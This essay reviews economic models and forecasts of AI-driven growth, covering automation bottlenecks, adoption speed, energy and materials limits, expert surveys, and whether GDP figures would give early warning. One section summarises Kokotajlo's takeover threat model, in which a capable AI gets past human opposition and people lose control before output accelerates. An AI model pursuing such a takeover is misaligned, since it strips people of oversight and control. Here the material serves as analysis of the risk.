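In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) identified three ways in which AI could raise world growth to 30% a year. In the first, AI workers create new ideas as well as goods, so doubling all the inputs more than doubles output, and growth keeps accelerating. In the second, technology stands still but companies can build AI workers cheaply. At 2023 prices, they estimated that an AI able to replace one worker would cost about $15,000. At that cost, growth would exceed 30% a year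 if the economy invested a fifth of its output. Either of these mechanisms would have a lasting effect.

The third gives a one-off jump. Suppose that AI makes every task almost free except for a share f of them (a different f from the feedback above), and that the workers and machines that used to do the other tasks move to the remaining ones. Output then rises by a factor of

f^((1−ρ)/ρ),

where ρ is a negative number that measures how badly a shortage of one task holds back the rest. With a tenth of tasks left and ρ = −1, output rises 100-fold. At ρ = −2 it rises 32-fold. However severe the bottleneck, output would still rise at least tenfold, because the remaining tasks would have ten times as many workers. Binder uses the same reasoning when he says that if humans still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more of them.

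How fast output grows during such a jump depends on how long automation takes.

| Years that the jump takes | Yearly growth, tenfold jump | Yearly growth, hundredfold jump |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 115% | 364% |
| 5 | 58% | 151% |
| 10 | 26% | 58% |
| 30 | 8% | 17% |

A one-time jump in output is the clearest way to get a short fast era. During a tenfold jump, output could double every year for three years and then return to 3% growth, without a disaster or physical limit causing the slowdown. A fourfold jump would be enough for two years of doubling. But the same jump spread over thirty years would look like a long boom.

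Erdil and Besiroglu consider this the weakest of their three arguments. Nobody knows what share of tasks would remain unautomated, and the formula assumes unlimited AI labor for the rest. They estimated that the world's computers at the time could run at most 100 million human-level AI workers. If automated tasks never got more than ten times their present input, output could rise at most tenfold, even with full automation.

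Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI could affect the world economy, combines the one-off gain from automating tasks with the lasting gain from building more AI workers. It holds the general level of technology constant. When AI can do every task, output grows roughly in proportion to capital, so fast growth continues. Users can also add an input in fixed supply, such as land. If land accounted for 10% of production, people reinvested a fixed share of output, and capital did not wear out, capital's growth rate would halve by the time the capital stock had grown a thousandfold. A fixed input like this would therefore slow fast growth gradually rather than end it abruptly.

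In the model in *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), economic growth speeds up well before full automation. It exceeds 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, and 30% a year once AI can do 50% to 70%. When the model assumes cautious investors, workers who cannot change jobs, and AI companies that capture only part of the value of their research, growth is still 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks.

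These numbers are more useful as a guide to how growth could speed up than as forecasts. The model's standard settings give growth of 23% for 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call far too aggressive to be plausible. The same settings imply that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about fifty times what OpenAI and its partners had promised for Stargate, their data center project. The model treats manual and mental work alike, so it leaves out the difficulty of building robots.

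In the growth model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), companies automate tasks by collecting data, which become less useful as they pile up. Growth stays finite if the stock of machines is fixed, but if people can add to it, data and machines reinforce each other and output becomes infinite in a finite time. Whether a jump in output turns into a lasting acceleration could therefore depend on whether investors can keep adding machines.

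### Delays, materials, energy and permits

Most factories take one to two years to build. Tesla finished its Shanghai plant in 168 days, and Binder thinks robot crews could routinely match or beat that. A delay costs more in a fast economy because capital stuck on a building site could have been multiplying elsewhere. If all output becomes new capital after a delay of τ years and nothing wears out, the growth rate satisfies

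g = p · e^(−g·τ).

A six-month delay lengthens the doubling time from 10 months to 14 if p = 0.8, and from one month to three and a half if p = 8. With this delay, capital that is ten times as productive makes the economy double only about four times as fast. Hanson's monthly doubling would be very hard to achieve, because the economy would have to double six times before each new factory opened. Capital would have to produce more than 500 times its own value every year, or about 17 times its value if the delay were one month.

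Permits could add to the delay, and Binder's fastest estimates leave out the time regulators take. He accepts that rules would slow deployment but thinks they could not stop it, because any state or country that allowed robot factories would soon be much richer than its neighbors. Erdil and Besiroglu similarly point to Britain, which banned exports of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers got both out anyway, and Parliament had repealed the bans by the 1840s.

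These replies apply better to a general ban than to a slow permit for every new factory. A five-year ban postpones fast growth by five years, while a permit rule that adds two years to each project slows growth for as long as the rule lasts. But in Binder's calculation, an average delay of two years per building lengthens the doubling time only from about 11 months to 17, before allowing for depletion or consumption.

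Financing could also limit the speed of automation. Edhan and Hellman (2026) point out in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* that part of today's investment comes from workers' savings, which shrink if automation cuts wages. Automation can finance itself only when the owners of machines and AI save enough to cover the whole cost. Suppose output is 100, owners receive 40 and save 30% of it, and workers receive 60 and save 10%. Owners then save 12 and workers save 6, for a total of 18. If wages fell to 30 and owners received 70, the owners alone would save 21. But a very fast automation program could run short of money if wages fell before the owners' income had grown enough to replace workers' savings.

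Most minerals are plentiful enough for several doublings. Binder estimates that mining a ton of copper would take 1.4 times as much capital in an economy twice today's size, and 3.3 times as much in one ten times as large. Aluminum could replace copper in most electrical uses. Oil is a harder limit, because building a second economy the size of today's would take 700 to 1,000 billion of the 1,500 billion barrels that remain. With current methods, there isn't enough oil for an economy five times as large.

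Switching to solar power would avoid the oil limit but slow growth. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* calculates that solar plants take about 1.57 years to produce output worth their cost, including everything that goes into making them. An economy that runs on them cannot grow faster than 1/1.57, or about 0.64 a year. Including other industries lowers the maximum to 0.48 a year, which means doubling every 17 months. With today's energy sources, the economy could double in about seven months. Both doubling times assume full reinvestment.

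Better technology could make energy much less of a constraint. Binder sketches a solar grid that could double in two to three weeks, using thin panels designed to last only one year. The design depends on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale, and he concedes that chips, robots and vehicles might be harder to speed up. Growth that fast would soon meet other limits. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate that if AI raised the growth of electricity demand from 3% to 15% a year, people would exhaust all of Earth's energy resources within decades. On Binder's path, electricity would grow even faster, at about 17% a year during the first doubling and 35% during the second.

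In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, one reader argued that the most advanced chips would be the main bottleneck, because their supply chain is complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips make up only a small part of the capital that a fast-growing economy needs, but admitted that his broad industry categories could hide such a bottleneck. Another reader asked who would buy a car every other day. Others answered that factories can supply one another, and that governments in an arms race could absorb any amount of output. Physical output would then grow without benefiting consumers much.

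### What is possible and what is likely

An Effective Altruism Forum member who reposted the interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Binder, Moorhouse 2026) commented that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible "but say very little about its likelihood." The objection is fair, because an input-output table can show how fast a robot economy could expand, but not whether engineers will make robots that can do all the work or whether owners will invest in factories rather than consume.

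Binder says that economists who forecast slow growth may be right, but only if full automation doesn't happen, and he regards whether it will happen as a question about technology, not economics. That goes too far, because even after full automation, his own doubling times range from about four months to three years depending on how much people save, how many hours factories run and which production methods they use. These are partly economic and political choices. Erdil and Besiroglu, who also consider regulation and other obstacles, put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth (above 30% a year) this century at about even.

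## Why do many economists expect the change to take decades?

Binder's doubling times apply once robots can do all the necessary work and investors are building factories as fast as they can. Many economists think the economy will take decades to get there, even if AI itself improves very quickly. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) agree that an explosion in AI capabilities has already begun, but they consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline. At 4.5% a year, output takes almost 16 years to double.

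Most forecasts of a long transition depend on the ideas that some tasks will stay slow and expensive after AI has made others almost free, and that companies will take years to adopt AI even where it works well.

### Why one slow task matters so much

Suppose that producing a house takes two tasks, design and construction, and that each accounts for half of the cost. AI then makes design m times as productive and leaves construction unchanged. In a CES formula like the one Hanson used for growth regimes, output rises by a factor of

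[½ · m^((σ−1)/σ) + ½]^(σ/(σ−1)),

where σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task can make up for a shortage of the other. At σ = 0.5 the formula simplifies to 2 / (1 + 1/m).

| Productivity of design | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times higher | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.39 | 1.41 |
| 10 times higher | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| 100 times higher | 1.35 | 1.98 | 4.5 | 10 |
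| Infinite | 1.35 | 2 | 8 | No limit |

Whenever σ is below 1, output has a ceiling, however good the AI becomes. In this example construction sets that ceiling, so economists call it a weak link. Design also becomes a smaller part of the economy as it improves. At σ = 0.5, its share of costs falls from a half to 9% when it is ten times as productive, and to 1% at a hundred times.

If the designers all became builders and were equally good at the new job, output could rise up to fourfold at σ = 0.5 instead of twofold. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula makes the same assumption, which is why it gives a hundredfold increase when a tenth of tasks remain. If nobody moved to the remaining tasks, output would rise only tenfold. Retraining takes time, so even an economy that eventually gets the larger increase may take many years to reach it.

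### A full model of weak links

Jones and Tonetti applied this reasoning to the United States in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). Software makes up about 2% of US output, so at σ = 0.5 infinitely productive software would raise output by only about 2%. They also considered a case in which AI does half of all paid work, worth a third of output, with infinite productivity. At σ = 0.3, the value they prefer, output would rise by less than a fifth.

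That calculation assumes the displaced workers do no other work. If they moved to the remaining human tasks and did them equally well, labor on those tasks would double and output would rise by about 48%. This is still far from explosive growth, but it is more than twice the original gain.

Jones and Tonetti also studied how automation contributed to past growth. They asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in several industries and estimate how far businesses had automated each one over the decades. They concluded that machines get better at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people get better at theirs. Most growth therefore comes from automating more tasks. If American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, the economy would have lost 87% of its later productivity growth.

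These results are preliminary and depend heavily on ChatGPT's answers. Jones and Tonetti estimate that, for private business as a whole, machines improve at least 3.6 points a year faster than people. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

Their model has a feedback loop: automation raises output, higher output funds more research, and research makes further automation possible. They ran it with two settings. In the first, machines keep improving at the average pace of private business, and growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been without the acceleration. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% in 2030, approaches 10% by 2040 and becomes infinite shortly before 2060. Even this version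 takes almost thirty years to go from 6% growth to infinite growth, about as long as Roodman's smooth curve does.

The usual reply is that AI will eventually take over the weak links too. Jones and Tonetti accept that it might, and their long-run results depend on whether it does. If machines can eventually do every task, growth explodes under both settings. If people must always do 3% of the tasks, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. They suggest calming a patient with dementia through a confused night and rewiring a renovated building as examples of tasks that could remain human. Under the private business settings, an observer could not tell these two futures apart for the next 75 years.

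The computer industry's past rate of improvement is also a doubtful upper limit, because human researchers achieved it and automated research could be much faster. But these settings imply that growth was already 4.2% in 2020, about twice its actual trend, so they overstate growth at the start even if they turn out to understate it later. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) cites the paper as an example of the wider dispute, which it traces largely to economists' belief that weak links seriously constrain growth.

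### How long adoption takes

A task that AI can do remains a weak link until someone uses AI to do it. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects 14 forecasts and their assumptions, and several of the forecasts rely on how slowly earlier technologies spread. Aghion and Bunel note that electricity took about 30 years to raise productivity. Economists at Goldman Sachs assume that productivity booms start about 20 years after a breakthrough, when roughly half of businesses have adopted it.

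The lowest forecast in the collection, by the economist Daron Acemoglu, shows how much adoption can matter. Acemoglu starts from an estimate that AI could affect 20% of US tasks and assumes that businesses will find it profitable to automate 23% of these within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. With savings of 27% on the labor cost of each, productivity rises by no more than 0.71% over the decade, or 0.07% a year. If businesses automated all the tasks AI could affect, the same arithmetic would give about 3% over the decade. Faster adoption alone therefore can't turn this forecast into explosive growth, which would also require AI to do many more tasks or do them much more cheaply.

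Recent US figures suggest that AI adoption is still at an early stage. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from AI company Anthropic's research institute, cites a government survey in which 18% of firms used AI in late 2025. These firms employed 32% of workers, but most used it for only a few tasks and only some of the time. The paper assumes that by mid-2026 people were using AI for a tenth of the work it could help with.

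Past technologies may be a poor guide to AI, because they could not install themselves. An AI agent that can read a company's records and write the software to connect its systems could do much of the work of adoption. Competition would also push companies to adopt AI quickly, since the first to automate could undercut the others. New companies can start with AI without reorganizing an existing business. These arguments are strongest for office work in competitive industries. Hospitals, schools and government offices face less competition, and an agent that installs itself still has to wait for any regulatory approval or robots it needs.

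### What stretches the transition

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) shows how the same technology could bring either an abrupt change or an endless one. In the paper's model, AI competes directly with some workers, such as customer service staff and routine coders. Producing AI requires labor from both these workers and others whom AI can't replace, such as system architects and researchers. The transition begins when AI becomes productive enough to compete with the replaceable workers, and ends when none of them work outside the AI sector.

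Let c be the weight of irreplaceable workers in producing AI. In the model's main numerical example, where the three kinds of labor matter equally in the rest of the economy, AI's productivity must rise between the start and the end of the transition by a factor of

((1 + c) / (1 − c))^c.

Jackson and Kanik measure the transition only in AI productivity. The last two columns of the table convert that measure into years for two assumed rates of improvement.

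| Weight of irreplaceable workers, c | Required rise in AI productivity | Years if it doubles every year | Years if it rises 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Immediate | Immediate |
| 0.5 | 1.7-fold | 0.8 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 4.3-fold | 2.1 | 15 |
| 0.9 | 14-fold | 3.8 | 28 |
| 1 | No end | No end | No end |

The transition takes longest when AI improves slowly and its production relies on people it can't replace. A monopoly also slows the transition, because a single seller would charge more for AI and restrict its use. A higher ratio of replaceable to irreplaceable workers delays both the start and the end of the transition but doesn't change the required rise in productivity.

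If AI learned to do the researchers' jobs as well, c would fall toward zero and the transition would become abrupt. The long transitions therefore assume that AI research continues to depend on people, which forecasters of a software intelligence explosion dispute. The model also leaves out the time needed to sign contracts or put up buildings, so real transitions would take longer than the shortest figures in the table.

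### Moll and Imas's five conditions

Moll and Imas accept that standard growth theory allows output to double every year, and that a textbook model can produce an explosion with parameters that look harmless. They think double-digit growth in practice requires five things, all of them at once:

- Businesses automate work quickly throughout the economy.
- People keep spending a large share of their money on the things that AI makes cheap.
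- Someone buys the extra output, and companies invest to produce it.
- Cyberattacks using AI don't destroy much of the new wealth.
- AI automates research, so that technology itself improves explosively.

The five conditions are not independent, because an AI that automated research would probably speed up automation elsewhere too. They are therefore more likely to all hold than if they were independent, in which case an 80% chance for each would give only a one-in-three chance for all five. The fifth condition may not be necessary, because Binder's fully automated economy doubles in one to three years without it. The second is harder to dismiss. If AI makes legal advice and software almost free, people may spend the savings on childcare, restaurants or houses in good locations, and those would then make up most of the economy.

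Moll and Imas also recommend starting with how rich people will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate that requires. Becoming twice as rich takes growth of 4.7% a year, and becoming ten times as rich takes 16.6%. At that higher rate, people would be a hundred times as rich after 30 years. A slow start raises the growth needed later. If growth stayed at 2% for the first five years, doubling output within 15 years would require 6.1% a year over the next ten.

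Comparing a forecast with people's sense of how rich they could plausibly become is a good safeguard against quoting double-digit growth rates carelessly, but it can't show whether a new growth regime is coming. People base that sense on the economy they know, so it would have misled them before the Industrial Revolution.

Total output may also be a poor measure of how much AI changes people's lives. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarizes a paper by Jones and says that AI could advance rapidly and cause major changes while growth looks fairly ordinary for up to two decades. It also mentions possible health gains, which people discuss less than jobs and output. A treatment that prevented most cancers could matter enormously to patients without adding much to measured growth.

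### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

Korinek and colleagues offer three scenarios for the United States in 2030. They attach no probabilities to them and say they are not predictions.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks within AI's reach | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work people actually use AI for | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
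| Output growth in the year to January 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Output compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of all work that people do with AI or hand over to it, which is 4%, 12% and 30%. In the extreme scenario, AI does nine-tenths of this work without a worker, and no new human tasks replace the ones it takes over. Pay in cognitive occupations (mostly office and professional) ends up 11.5% lower than it would have been without AI, while pay in other occupations ends up 34% higher.

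The model includes weak links, with σ at 0.5, but leaves out recessions, financial crises and advances in robotics, which could change the results. Its feedback from AI to research is also weak. AI adds less than 1% to the stock of ideas even in the extreme scenario, a figure Korinek and colleagues call a likely lower bound. The speed at which investors can add capital matters more in the short run. If investors respond much less readily to higher returns than the paper assumes, the extreme scenario's gain in output falls from 32% to 21%.

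These assumptions make it possible to separate the effects of capability and adoption. Between the modest and extreme scenarios, the share of tasks within AI's reach rises 2.5-fold, the logarithm of the gain on each task rises 2.7-fold, and adoption rises threefold. The model's productivity gain is roughly proportional to the product of these three factors, so adoption accounts for a little over a third of the difference. If AI became as capable as in the extreme scenario but spread only as widely as in the modest one, the productivity gain would be about a third as large as in the extreme scenario.

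The extreme scenario could also be the start of a short surge in growth. Korinek and colleagues end their scenarios at 2030, largely because they leave out robots. If their adoption curves continued, AI would be involved in 57% of all work by the start of 2033, close to the model's ceiling of 62%, the share of work that is cognitive. Wider use could then add little more growth, and the remaining gains would come from AI getting better at work it already did. But rising pay for physical work, the weak link in this model, would give companies a strong reason to build robots, and robots that worked well could start another surge.

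### How far apart the forecasts are

In 12 of the 14 forecasts in Cunningham's collection, AI adds between 0.07 and 2.8 percentage points to annual growth. In the other two, it adds 18 and 30 points. The figures are not strictly comparable, because some refer to productivity and others to total output, and they cover different countries and periods. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) puts the gap between the lowest and highest forecasts at nearly a quadrillion dollars by 2035.

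The two high figures come from models in which AI automates most or all work. Korinek and Suh get 18% by assuming full automation within 20 years. The 30% comes from GATE, whose lead author, Ege Erdil, doesn't personally expect the US economy to average 30% growth over the next ten years. Much of the range therefore reflects the models' assumptions rather than their authors' forecasts.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, forecasters with strong track records and members of the public. The median forecast in every group was that the US economy would grow 2.5% a year, half a percentage point above the usual medium-run projections. On average, economists gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress in AI by 2030, so few of them were assuming that AI would stall.

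Economists in the survey also forecast growth under a scenario of rapid progress, in which by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory as cheaply and reliably as humans. They still predicted growth of only 3.5% a year, although their answers varied much more than their ordinary forecasts. They gave this scenario a 14% chance, according to the summary in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Respondents were told that the scenario described what AI could do, and that regulation, social norms or technical problems could delay its use.

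*Transformative AI Faces an Untransformed Economy* (Pethokoukis, 2026) also reports that about 80% of economists, AI experts, expert forecasters and the public in the institute's spring survey expected little visible change between 2026 and the end of 2030. People can mean many things by little change, and four years is a short time, so this result is weak evidence about whether a transition in the 2030s would be fast or slow. In contrast, EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Jack Clark argued US output could reach that level under "singularity-like conditions".

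Experts don't rule out much faster growth later. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert gave advanced economies a one-in-ten chance of growing by at least 10% in 2050 if AI progresses rapidly. The typical growth forecasts alone don't show this possibility.

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records a wager made in August between Moll and Andrew Ho on one side and the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen on the other. MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US output per person is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. The comparison is with the previous peak so that a rebound from a recession doesn't count. MacAskill's side staked $60,000 against the other side's $240,000, so the bet breaks even if the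 chance of fast growth is 20%.

Those odds only roughly reflect each side's beliefs, because if growth exploded, everyone involved would probably be richer and the money would matter less to them. Moll's side could accept these odds even if it put the chance slightly above 20%, while MacAskill's side would need to put it higher than that. The extreme scenario would satisfy the bet in 2030. But output that grows by 15% a year takes five years to double, so MacAskill could win without a very short transition. Moll could win even if a very short transition began in 2035.

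### Is the disagreement about AI or about the economy?

Cunningham has argued that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. His own collection of forecasts seems to fit this, since the highest forecasts assume far more capable AI than the others do. Karger and colleagues found the opposite among experts, whose disagreement about long-run outcomes was mostly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. They reached this result by comparing how much forecasts differed within each scenario for AI progress with how much they differed between scenarios. They also found more disagreement within each group of experts than between groups, so a simple contrast between economists and AI researchers is misleading.

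Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, compared the US public with Anthropic's staff and found large differences in what they expect AI to be able to do. 91% of staff and 39% of the public expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of staff, but only 5% of US workers, expect it to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. People who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, and this relationship is about equally strong in both groups.

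These results are compatible because the surveys compare different people and ask about different outcomes. Anthropic's staff and the public may disagree mostly about AI, while economists who imagine the same AI still disagree about growth. In *The Great Inflection*, a debate for the magazine Asterisk, the economist Matt Clancy and the researcher Tamay Besiroglu both start from AI that can do most cognitive work and disagree about how fast the economy would then grow. Better AI alone won't settle that question, because someone who doubts that companies will reorganize quickly can accept every new benchmark result and still forecast 3% growth.

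The public also expects the use of AI to lag behind its capability. Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 US adults about eight tasks, from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery. The median respondent expected AI to manage six of them by 2030, but thought people would use it for only 40% of the work it could do. When the researchers put each person's answers into their model, the median result was growth of 5.3% a year, about twice what the people in Karger's survey forecast directly. Half the results fell between 3% and 10%.

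Slow adoption can also lead to either a long transition or a short one that starts late. The transition would be long if hospitals, builders and government offices each took decades to change, with output accelerating gradually. It would be short if most companies hesitated for 15 years while AI kept improving, and competition then forced them all to adopt it within three years. They would be adopting much better AI than was available at the start, so output might jump further. Moll and Imas's case for moderate growth over the next 10 to 15 years fits both paths equally well.

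## Would growth figures give warning of a short transition?

Growth figures, which most governments would use to find out whether a short transition had begun, average AI with everything else people produce. A small part of the economy can therefore grow very fast for years before it makes much difference to the total.

### How steady growth in one sector can look sudden

Suppose that an AI-driven sector makes up 1% of output and triples every year, while the rest of the economy grows by 3%. Total growth in any year is then

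g = 200% × s + 3% × (1 − s),

where s is the AI sector's share of output at the start of the year. The last column shows what total growth would be if the sector quadrupled every year instead.

| Year | AI sector | Everything else | Total output | AI share at year's end | Total growth | Total growth if AI quadruples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99 | 100 | 1% | – | – |
| 1 | 3 | 102 | 105 | 3% | 5% | 6% |
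| 2 | 9 | 105 | 114 | 8% | 9% | 14% |
| 3 | 27 | 108 | 135 | 20% | 19% | 42% |
| 4 | 81 | 111 | 192 | 42% | 42% | 113% |
| 5 | 243 | 115 | 358 | 68% | 86% | 210% |

The AI sector grows no faster in year 5 than in year 1. Total growth rises only because the sector becomes a larger share of the economy. If the sector had also tripled in each of the two years before the table begins, total growth in those years would have been 3.2% and 3.7%, which would look like ordinary growth for good years.

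This path barely meets Christiano's criterion for a slow takeoff, a four-year doubling of output before the first one-year doubling. Output rises by 92% over years 1 to 4, just short of doubling. But if the four years can start on any date, the first four-year doubling ends about a month into year 5, some two months before the first one-year doubling begins.

A sector that quadruples every year fails the test. To see why, let the sector be x times as large as the rest of the economy and grow m-fold a year. Output doubles over the next year if

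m·x + 1.03 = 2(x + 1), or x = 0.97 / (m − 2).

If the AI sector triples each year (m = 3), the one-year doubling of output begins when the sector is almost as large as the rest of the economy. If the sector quadruples each year (m = 4), the doubling begins when it is only half as large as the rest, so AI has added less to output beforehand, and output has risen by about 67% in the previous four years. Output doubles in the four years before the one-year doubling only if the AI sector grows less than about 3.2-fold a year, whatever its starting size.

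The example develops an argument from *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, an online post suggesting that AI could improve gradually yet have little effect on GDP until it was close to transforming the economy. A reply, evidently by Christiano, also puts the boundary at roughly a tripling every year. Its author had raised his chance of a fast takeoff from 30% to between 40% and 50%, but most of that was for paths close to the boundary.

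The reply lists several reasons why the real economy might accelerate more gradually than this. AI and people may produce more together than they could separately, which would make AI valuable earlier. New computers take time to build, and investment in AI can't keep growing at its recent pace forever. But automated AI research could speed up the sector while it is still too small to affect total output.

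On the tripling path, output reaches double its level of a year earlier about a quarter of the way into year 6. An observer who took the 9% growth of year 2 as the first clear sign would have a little over three years of warning, and one who waited for 19% growth would have a little over two. Anyone watching the AI sector directly could have noticed the tripling when the sector was 0.01% of output, more than four years before the table begins. But many small industries grow quickly for a few years and then stop, so watching them gives earlier warnings but many more false alarms.

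### Could control slip away before growth speeds up?

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objects to using output as the main measure of a takeoff. He is more concerned with a point of no return, after which people have lost most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. They might reach this point when someone deploys a dangerous system, or years earlier if events have gone badly wrong.

Kokotajlo argues that AI's capabilities would cause both the loss of control and the acceleration of output, but that the two effects may require different capabilities and take different lengths of time to appear. He therefore sees no reason to expect them at the same time, and thinks the point of no return will probably come first.

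In one of his scenarios, companies need several years to deploy new robots and self-driving cars. Before they finish, a more powerful AI arrives that needs much less time to neutralize its opponents. By the time the earlier inventions reach the whole economy, much better ones exist, and growth goes from 3% to 300% without a period at 30%. In another scenario, human-level AI costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It is too expensive to change the economy quickly but clever enough to get past human opposition. Output later doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year, so the takeoff counts as slow even though people lost control near the start.

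Kokotajlo's historical example is European conquest. By 1700, European states ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, but world output still seemed to be on its old trend. It began to grow much faster only during the next 150 years. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on the comparison. The conquests also took about two centuries and were obvious to the people living through them, so the example shows that output can be a late signal but doesn't show that other signals would be absent.

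Defenders of output as a measure reply that it still tracks the power to change the world. An army of robots needs metal, chips and electricity, so whoever can produce more of these can do more. An AI able to take over the world could presumably also do a great deal of profitable work, and its owners would have a strong reason to sell that work first. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano still expects growth to accelerate before the point of no return, partly because companies could deploy new AI within months, before a much better version existed.

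This reply is convincing for changes that need a lot of new construction, but less so for political control, which depends mostly on who commands existing resources. A coup can give a new leader control of an army without adding anything to GDP. Growth figures are therefore a reasonable guide to when the world might become much richer, but a government that relied on them to decide when to worry about losing control of AI could react too late.

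### What GDP leaves out

GDP can miss the early effects of AI even as a measure of production. It values output at market prices, so free services add nothing directly. Suppose a client who used to pay a lawyer $300 for a contract gets an equally good one from a chatbot for $1. If statisticians treat the two as the same service, they record unchanged output at a lower price. If they treat the chatbot as a new product, they record $299 less output, although the client is better off. Measured output rises only when the client spends the savings on something else and someone produces more of it.

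Research is hard to value too. Statisticians generally value a company's in-house research at its cost. If AI did the work of 100,000 researchers for the price of 1,000, the accounts would show roughly the work of 1,000. The reply to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* notes that the same takeoff could look fast or slow depending on how one values AI research compared with other mental work.

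New technologies can even reduce growth at first. The economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt point out that steam engines, electric motors and computers all required costly restructuring. A company that reorganizes pays the costs immediately and gets most of the benefits later. A year of weak growth is therefore poor evidence that AI won't soon have a large effect on the economy.

GDP figures also take time to appear. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) normally publishes its first estimate about a month after a quarter ends. After the government shutdown of 2025, the first estimate for July to September came out on December 23, twelve weeks after the quarter ended, in BEA's *Gross Domestic Product, 3rd Quarter 2025 (Initial Estimate) and Corporate Profits (Preliminary)* (2025). That delay would use up little of a three-year warning. But in Hanson's economy, which doubles every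 month, output would be almost seven times larger by the time the figure came out.

Early estimates can also be quite inaccurate. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate), 4th Quarter and Year 2025* (2026) put growth in the fourth quarter of 2025 at an annual rate of 0.7%, but a chart in Brown (2026), *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, now shows 0.2%. For the first half of 2026, the lower figures come from BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) and the higher ones from BEA's *GDP Price Index* (2026). The third-quarter figures come from BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026).

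| Quarter | Earlier estimate (annual rate) | Later estimate | Revision, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | 0.7% | 0.2% | −0.5 |
| January–March 2026 | 2.1% | 2.5% | +0.4 |
| April–June 2026 | 1.5% | 2.2% | +0.7 |
| July–September 2026 | 3.4% | 4.3% | +0.9 |

The average revision was about 0.6 points, up or down, and errors partly cancel over a full year. Revisions of this size could easily hide the 3.7% growth of the year before the table begins, but not the 9% growth of year 2 in the tripling example.

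### How far one strong year should move a forecaster

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 5% chance that a changeover has begun, and output then grows by 5% in a year. The forecaster believes that such a year has a 60% chance of happening if a changeover has begun and a 3% chance if it hasn't. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a changeover has begun is now

(0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.03) ≈ 51%.

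One strong year has raised the estimate from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 2. Most of that increase depends on the 3% figure, because a 5% year is good evidence only if such years are rare without a transition.

| Chance of a 5% year without a changeover | Starting from a 1% chance | Starting from a 5% chance | Starting from a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 38% | 76% | 94% |
| 3% | 17% | 51% | 83% |
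| 10% | 6% | 24% | 60% |

The 3% chance of a false alarm is difficult to estimate. World growth was close to 6% in 1965, and it was about 6% again in 2021, when economies recovered from the pandemic. A forecaster who counted every such year might choose 10% instead of 3%, which would lower the result from 51% to 24%. Forecasters can exclude recoveries by comparing output with its previous peak, as MacAskill and Moll do in their bet. But wars, changes in statistical methods and ordinary investment booms can also cause false alarms, and together they may well raise the chance above 3%.

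The result also depends on the starting estimate. Someone who finds the measured speed-up of AI research convincing might begin at 20% and end at 83%, while a skeptic who begins at 1% ends at 17%. Two people can therefore see the same growth figure, agree on how surprising it is, and still disagree about whether a transition is under way.

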